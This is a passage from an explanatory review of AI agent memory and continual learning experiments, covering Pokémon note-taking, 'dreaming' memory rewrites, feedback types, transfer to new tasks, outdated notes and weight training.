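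### Pokémon, a wrong note and a company archive

Anthropic also had Claude play *Pokémon Red*, a video game in which badges mark progress. After roughly 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge. It had made a file for every battle, every item and every character it met. These records went out of date as the game changed, and the model spent more and more effort managing them. At one point it created six files and deleted nine over 17 steps without making a move. Claude Fable 5 had about nine files and four badges at the same stage. It recorded plans, routes and tested rules, and left out anything the screen already showed, such as its money or position. For example, after seven failed attempts to catch one creature, it noted that changing the rhythm of its button presses had worked.

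This comparison shows that newer models take much better notes. It doesn't show how much the notes helped, because it doesn't include a run of either model without them. Fable 5 is also far stronger in other ways and might have won most of those badges without notes.

Anthropic's test of dreaming comes closer to a controlled experiment, though it covers only one case. Claude had noted the landmark on the wrong side of a mountain, and the mistake kept it from reaching the city beyond. Anthropic then ran dreaming on the same memory folder. Claude compared the note with the transcript, found the error and rewrote the note. With the corrected note, it crossed the mountain and reached the city. Both attempts began from the same folder, so the correction probably explains the difference, but game runs vary and there was only one run with each version of the note.

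A larger test used about 350,000 internal files from Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had bought in May. Over 128 dreaming sessions, agents running on Opus 5 read the files and built a wiki of linked pages. Claude then answered 25 questions about the files, and Anthropic measured the share of its grading criteria that the answers met. With the wiki alone, that share rose from 13% after two sessions to 48% after all 128. It was 53% with search alone and 61% with search and the full wiki together, which also used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question than search alone.

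Eight points on 25 questions is about two more correct answers, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The difference was larger on 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which required combining several documents. Claude scored 87% with a wiki and 73% with search alone. The wiki gave no clear advantage on a task where each answer was usually in a single document. In all of these tests, Claude was not learning from its earlier attempts at the questions, so it was more like a new employee reading the archive before starting work than one who improves by doing the job.

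Some developers doubt that the rewriting is necessary. *The bitter lesson for agent memory* (Kumar, 2026), an article on the vendor Hatchery's blog, reports that dreaming added nothing for strong models that could search the raw logs of their past sessions. This agrees with the good results for full histories in Continual Learning Bench. If the finding holds up, much of the condensing could wait until the agent needs the experience.

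### Hearing that an answer was wrong, and hearing why

The manager in the refund example told the assistant what to do differently. People at work often learn only that something went wrong, such as when a customer leaves unhappy or a form is rejected, and have to find the reason themselves. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) compared these two kinds of feedback in *Learning on the Job*. They work for The Memory Company and were testing its product, Spark, which stores lessons as short rules of the form "when this happens, do that".

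Tablan and colleagues tested agents on 97 simulated customer requests at a bank, for which the agents had to search about 700 policy documents. A request counted as solved if the bank's database ended up in exactly the right state. Each agent attempted every request four times, going through the full set before starting again. The baseline agent could search the policies but kept nothing between attempts. A second agent was told after each request only whether it had succeeded, which the researchers call learning from experience. A third was also given the correct sequence of actions after each failure, which they call instruction.

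With the model Mistral Large, the baseline agent succeeded in 6.4% of attempts, the agent learning from experience in 10.3%, and the instructed agent in 17.0%. The improvement came between rounds. The instructed agent solved 9 requests in the first round and 23 in the fourth, while the one learning from experience went from 5 to 14. Of the 84 requests the baseline never solved, the instructed agent solved 22 at least once and the one learning from experience only 5. Claude Sonnet 5 started higher and also improved with instruction, from 24.8% to 39.7%. Tablan and colleagues didn't test it with experience alone because of the cost.

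So agents can learn from being told only whether they succeeded, but on these tasks they learned much more from a correction. This matters for the comparison with an employee, who is expected to work out a good deal without being told. Hearing only the result gives an agent an approach to build on only if the agent happened to succeed. If it failed, it learns one approach to avoid but not what would have worked.

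Tablan and colleagues also tested whether the agents kept what they had learned. When Mistral Large solved a request in one round, it solved the same request in the next round 88% of the time after learning from experience and 65% of the time after instruction. The rate may be lower after instruction because instruction led to success on harder requests, which the agent was more likely to fail the next time. Agents can also repeat a success without memory if the request is easy for them, so these rates don't measure only what the agents retained. Sonnet 5 repeated its successes 70% of the time with no memory, and instruction raised that to 83%.

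The benchmark's standard test of reliability counts a request only if the agent solves it on all four attempts. Memory made no difference to Mistral Large's score on this test, as all three versions passed 3.1% of the requests. But the test was designed for systems that don't change, and it can hide learning. An agent that fails the first attempt, learns the rule and then succeeds three times in a row gets no credit.

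One objection is that the agents saw the same requests four times and, under instruction, were given the answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer phrased things differently each time, and that the agent had to recognise when a rule applied. They also let each model read the other's notes. Mistral Large solved 28.9% of attempts with Sonnet 5's notes, more than Sonnet 5 solved without notes, so the notes clearly contained information that a different model could use.

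The first round nevertheless suggests that the learning was narrow. By the time an agent reached the last requests in that round, its memory held lessons from most of the others, yet its first-round score was statistically no better than the baseline's. Lessons about one request did not noticeably help with the next. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, where each request tends to depend on its own rule. They ran each condition only once and gave the agents perfectly reliable feedback, which few workplaces can offer.

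### Two figures from the sales material

In Anthropic's publicity for memory, the Japanese internet company Rakuten reports a more dramatic result, with its agents making 97% fewer errors on the first pass. A product manager put the reduction at 90% in *memory and dreaming for self learning agents*, the Anthropic talk that introduced dreaming. Neither figure comes with a published control, such as the same agents doing the same work without memory, so a new model or better instructions might account for part of the drop. Even if memory caused all of it, the agents may have learned only a few things, because one note can prevent many errors when the work is repetitive. If nine out of ten mistakes come from the same missing rule about refunds, writing that rule down eliminates 90% of them.

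The other figure comes from *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, in which Anthropic reports a 39% improvement on an internal test of agentic search, where an agent looks for information over many steps. That result combines the memory tool with context editing, which clears old search results out of the context window. Context editing alone produced a 29% improvement. Much of the benefit therefore came from keeping long searches from filling the context window, and an agent can use memory for that purpose without carrying lessons from one task to the next.

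## Whether the gains carry over to new tasks and survive change

Someone who accepts these gains can still say that the agent has acquired no skill. They may mean that the gains disappear when the tasks change, that the notes fail as they pile up or go out of date, or that the model is no better without the notes. Experiments can test the first two objections. The third is true by definition if the weights stay fixed, because removing the notes leaves the same model as before. It needs testing only if the weights change too, as they do in some newer experiments.

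### Tasks with shared parts

How much past experience helps with a new task depends on what the two have in common. The bank requests in Tablan and colleagues' test had little in common. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) controls for this with two kinds of task sequence, which cover coding, research and language reasoning. In compositional sequences, later tasks can reuse a partial solution, a piece of evidence or a workflow from earlier ones. Naive sequences aren't designed to allow such reuse.

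AgentCL measures plasticity, stability and generalisation, according to the survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026). Plasticity is how much the agent learns during a first pass through the sequence of tasks. Stability is whether it can still use what it stored when its memory is frozen. Generalisation is whether the benefit extends to tasks kept out of the sequence.

The compositional sequences clearly separated memory designs that learn well from those that don't, but the naive sequences hardly did. On naive sequences and held-out tasks, memory often added little and sometimes made the agent worse. This suggests that agents mostly carry over reusable pieces, and that any system will show little learning on a test without them. Results from *ContinualSkillBench* also support this. It has 100 linked subtasks in each of five fields, and agents generally did better by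 working through them in order, though the size of the gain varied widely by model and field.

Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, ran a stricter test with the grid puzzles that come back with new inputs. An agent first worked through 200 instances of 25 puzzles. They then froze it and gave it 100 new instances of those puzzles and 100 puzzles it had never seen. The result is the share of the feedback budget that the agent saved:

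share saved = (budget used without memory − budget used with memory) / budget used without memory

| What the system kept | Familiar puzzles | New puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash, notes as the agent software prompts them | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, told to keep one tested program per puzzle | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, notes as the agent software prompts them | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained weights | 0.57 | 0.29 |

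The 0.07 is within the margin of error of zero, so only the trained weights measurably helped with new puzzles. Lenton and colleagues trained them by letting Qwen play, then adjusting a small set of add-on weights to make it imitate what GLM, a stronger model with expert advice, would have done in the same positions. When GLM wrote Qwen's notes instead and both models had the advice, Qwen saved 0.34 on familiar puzzles and nothing measurable on new ones.

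The familiar and new puzzles share many basic operations, such as shifting objects or filling cells, so some learning could carry over. The 0.29 is better than it looks, because the input alone doesn't reveal a new puzzle's rule, so nobody could save the whole budget. But part of the 0.29 came from learning to operate the agent software. Before training, Qwen solved only 18 of the new puzzles inside that software and 31 in a simpler set-up. After training it solved between 47 and 52, so it must also have learned something about the puzzles.

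This is the best evidence here for the sceptics, but it comes from small models, and the training depended on a stronger teacher. Lenton and colleagues attribute the lack of transfer to what these agents stored, either a whole program for one puzzle or general advice. A library of reusable operations might do better, since earlier puzzle-solving programs that built such libraries went on to solve harder puzzles.

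### When fine-tuning generalises worse than retrieval

Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, found that knowledge in text generalised and knowledge in the weights did not in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They fine-tuned four small models on easy types of task and tested them on hard types left out of the training. For example, an agent trained to clean objects might have to heat one.

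For retrieval, the system put the two most similar past attempts in full into the context window. The table gives the percentage of hard tasks each version completed.

| Model | Retrieval alone | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-tuning, retrieval added afterwards | Fine-tuning with retrieved attempts in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3-8B | 47.5 | 34.4 | 67.2 | 88.5 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 4.9 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 73.8 |
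| Qwen 2.5-7B | 70.5 | 21.3 | 70.5 | 90.2 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-1M | 54.1 | 23.0 | 68.9 | 91.8 |

With fine-tuning alone, Ministral reached 98.6% on the easy tasks but only 34.4% on the hard ones. All four models did better on hard tasks with retrieval and unchanged weights than with fine-tuning alone. Each model did best when trained with past attempts in its context window, which taught it to work from examples. In a second simulation, of school science, this combination of training and retrieval was again clearly better than fine-tuning alone for three of the four models, although the best of them completed only 42.2% of the hard tasks.

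Fine-tuning fits the weights to the training examples, but it isn't guaranteed to find a rule that also covers other tasks. It may only fit the habits that work on easy ones. In their theoretical case for training, Xu and colleagues assume a learner that can find the true rule, but ordinary fine-tuning evidently did not find it here. An example in the context window can supply a missing procedure when the task requires it.

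An important limitation of this comparison is that the collection of past attempts included expert attempts at the hard types of task, so even a model that had not been trained on those tasks could retrieve examples of them. Without retrieval, the untrained Ministral completed none of the hard tasks. It completed 11.5% when it could retrieve only attempts at easy tasks, and 47.0% when it retrieved attempts at hard ones. Text from other kinds of task therefore helped a little, but most of the benefit came from closely matching examples.

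Another result is closer to learning from one's own experience. Ministral, trained to use retrieved attempts, first tried 61 hard household tasks without any retrieved attempts and failed them all. It did substantially better the second time, with its own failed attempts in its context window. The same procedure made its performance worse in the science simulation.

### When the facts change

The newsletter *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026), which a memory vendor sponsors, reports that after facts changed, an agent that only ever added to its memory scored 0.21, lower than the 0.31 scored by an agent with no memory. The scores come from *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), which simulated a choice between tools and then reversed which tools worked.

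Suppose the memory brings up an outdated entry with probability ξ and the agent follows it with probability η. That costs the agent at least ξη in accuracy, so memory does more harm than good once

ξη > b,

where b is the benefit from entries that are still correct. If the old entry comes up 80% of the time and the agent follows it half the time, the remaining entries have to add more than 40 percentage points to make up for it.

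The problem here is how the system updates its memory. Keeping only the latest successful choice didn't help either (0.21 again), because the system kept the outdated entry until it had a new success to record. Zhou and colleagues' method, which also counts failures, raised the score to 0.95. It retires an entry when fewer than about a third of recent outcomes support it, but keeps a copy for later checking.

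So a better method repaired the fault, but in a simulation where a fixed program, rather than a language model, made the choices. A language model might notice that a note had stopped working and try something else. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) tested real agents on a database whose structure changed partway through the job. Over the whole job, the average reward was 0.215 without memory, 0.500 with notes drawn from past sessions, and 0.565 when a separate process also queried the database to check and refresh the notes. The averages for both kinds of notes rose slightly after the change, so outdated entries did no lasting damage. But agents don't always notice changes. Asawa and colleagues found some that did poorly just after such a change, and Bronsdon's agent reported a vendor approval as pending a week after Bronsdon had cleared it.

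Changes that affect other facts are harder to handle. If finance moves the end of the financial year, the deadlines for several reports move too, even if nobody says so. *MEME* tested six memory systems on 100 constructed histories with changes of this kind. On average, the systems gave the right consequence 2.9% of the time and recognised that an old answer had become uncertain 1.4% of the time. This too is a failure of updating, and most stronger models didn't fix it, though a file-based agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 was an exception.

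Changing a model's weights can also damage what it already knows. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested ways of teaching a small model, Qwen3-8B, facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. Under self-distillation, which trains the model while keeping it close to its previous version, the score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. A method that only rewrites the model's instructions worked best for the new facts, and its score on unchanged facts fell less, from 0.32 to 0.26. Reinforcement learning performed best overall.

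In the same study, the model moved through three unrelated subjects, and only self-distillation left it at or above its starting level in all of them. Rewriting the instructions produced a large gain in finance, but that gain almost vanished after the model moved to biology. The best place to store a lesson seems to depend on whether the work requires replacing old knowledge or adding to it.

### Notes that don't reach the model, or don't matter

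A correct and current note is useless if the model never sees it. In Lenton and colleagues' experiment, GLM-5.3 Flash saw the right rule on only 40 of 154 occasions. It had written the rules down, so the fault lay in how the agent software found the notes. Telling the agent to keep one tested program per puzzle largely fixed this, as the rise from 0.12 to 0.74 shows, but a person had to supply that method. Lenton works for a company that builds agent systems, though it built none of the ones that did badly here.

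Showing the model more notes does not always help. Hu, Long and Wang (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, point out that old and new experiences compete for space in the context window, so an agent can forget at retrieval even when nothing has been deleted from its files. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), stored skills for repairing code helped when the agent saw them only on the kind of task they came from, but could lower overall performance when it retrieved them for every task.

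Agents also disregard notes they see. In one set of tests in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the retrieved text contained the up-to-date fact in 55 episodes, and the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. Better retrieval barely changed this.

The developer theahura (2026) reports in *Agentics* that letting coding agents search transcripts of past sessions brought no benefit on software tasks. The post gives no figures for these tests, but the finding goes against the interest of theahura's company, which sells agent tools and had built a product on the belief that transcripts were valuable.

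These agents already had thorough documentation and a written explanation for each code change. Those documents contained the useful parts of the transcripts, and searching the transcripts mostly turned up duplicates and abandoned ideas. No note was missing or badly retrieved. The result suggests that good notes can make the full transcripts unnecessary, but it doesn't show that notes don't help.

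theahura does identify a fault in updating. In thousands of sessions, no agent ever removed outdated material from its own context. The company now has agents propose changes to their shared instructions, and people accept fewer than 20% of them. theahura infers that the rest would have made the model worse, but some may only have been pointless. Human review deals with the problem, at the cost of someone's time every week.

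Other coding benchmarks have found a benefit from memory. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) used 68 tasks that an agent had failed three times without memory. On the tests that a correct repair should pass, the agent scored 18.1% without memory and between 23.2% and 28.6% with it, depending on the memory system. Choosing tasks that the agent had already failed favours memory somewhat, because an agent that had been unlucky could only improve.

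### Training a model to use its notes

If agents overlook or misuse good notes, companies can train them to read notes better. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) describes one such experiment, and the company has a commercial interest in the result.

A separate agent running on Claude models wrote notes about three collections: the files of an invented law firm, the data of an invented office-supplies business, and Engram's internal workspace. Engram then used reinforcement learning to train smaller models to answer questions using these notes. The reward combined accuracy with a penalty for cost. The notes didn't change during training, and the test questions differed from the training questions.

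Training raised accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points compared with giving the same models, untrained, the same notes and a carefully optimised prompt. It cost about 5–30% as much as building the notes. The trained models still outperformed untrained ones after 23 million tokens of edits to the notes, which suggests they had learned how to use notes and had not just memorised the original contents.

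This fits what Ferraz and colleagues found when they trained models on retrieved attempts. In both experiments, the weights hold a skill that stays useful and the text holds details that may change. But neither experiment shows a model improving through its ordinary work. Engram's models practised on a prepared set of questions with a reward for each answer, and never wrote their own notes.

As of late 2026, no major lab seems to have released a product that updates a model's weights from a customer's daily use. OpenAI's and Anthropic's dreaming features rewrite text, and in late November Bronsdon still described the underlying model as stateless.

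Cost is one obstacle. Judging by Engram's figures, a large customer could probably afford a single round of training, but daily updates would mean repeating it. They would also require a steady supply of graded tasks and checks that each update hadn't made the model worse at something else. Most offices don't grade their work in a form that a training program could use.

Privacy is harder to reconcile with the benefits of shared learning. Lenton and colleagues warn that if one model learns from many customers, information from one could reach another. A company could give each customer separate add-on weights, but it would then lose the shared experience. In Lenton and colleagues' experiment, training on two users' puzzles instead of one user's raised the saving on new puzzles from 0.29 to 0.40.

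Weights are also harder to correct than files, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* adds that a lesson stored in weights is harder to trace to its source or to let expire. If training has put the wrong refund rule into the weights, the company can restore an earlier copy, but it loses everything the model has learned since that copy was made. And theahura's reviewers could not read through a weight update and reject the bad parts, as they do with most of the text changes their agents propose.
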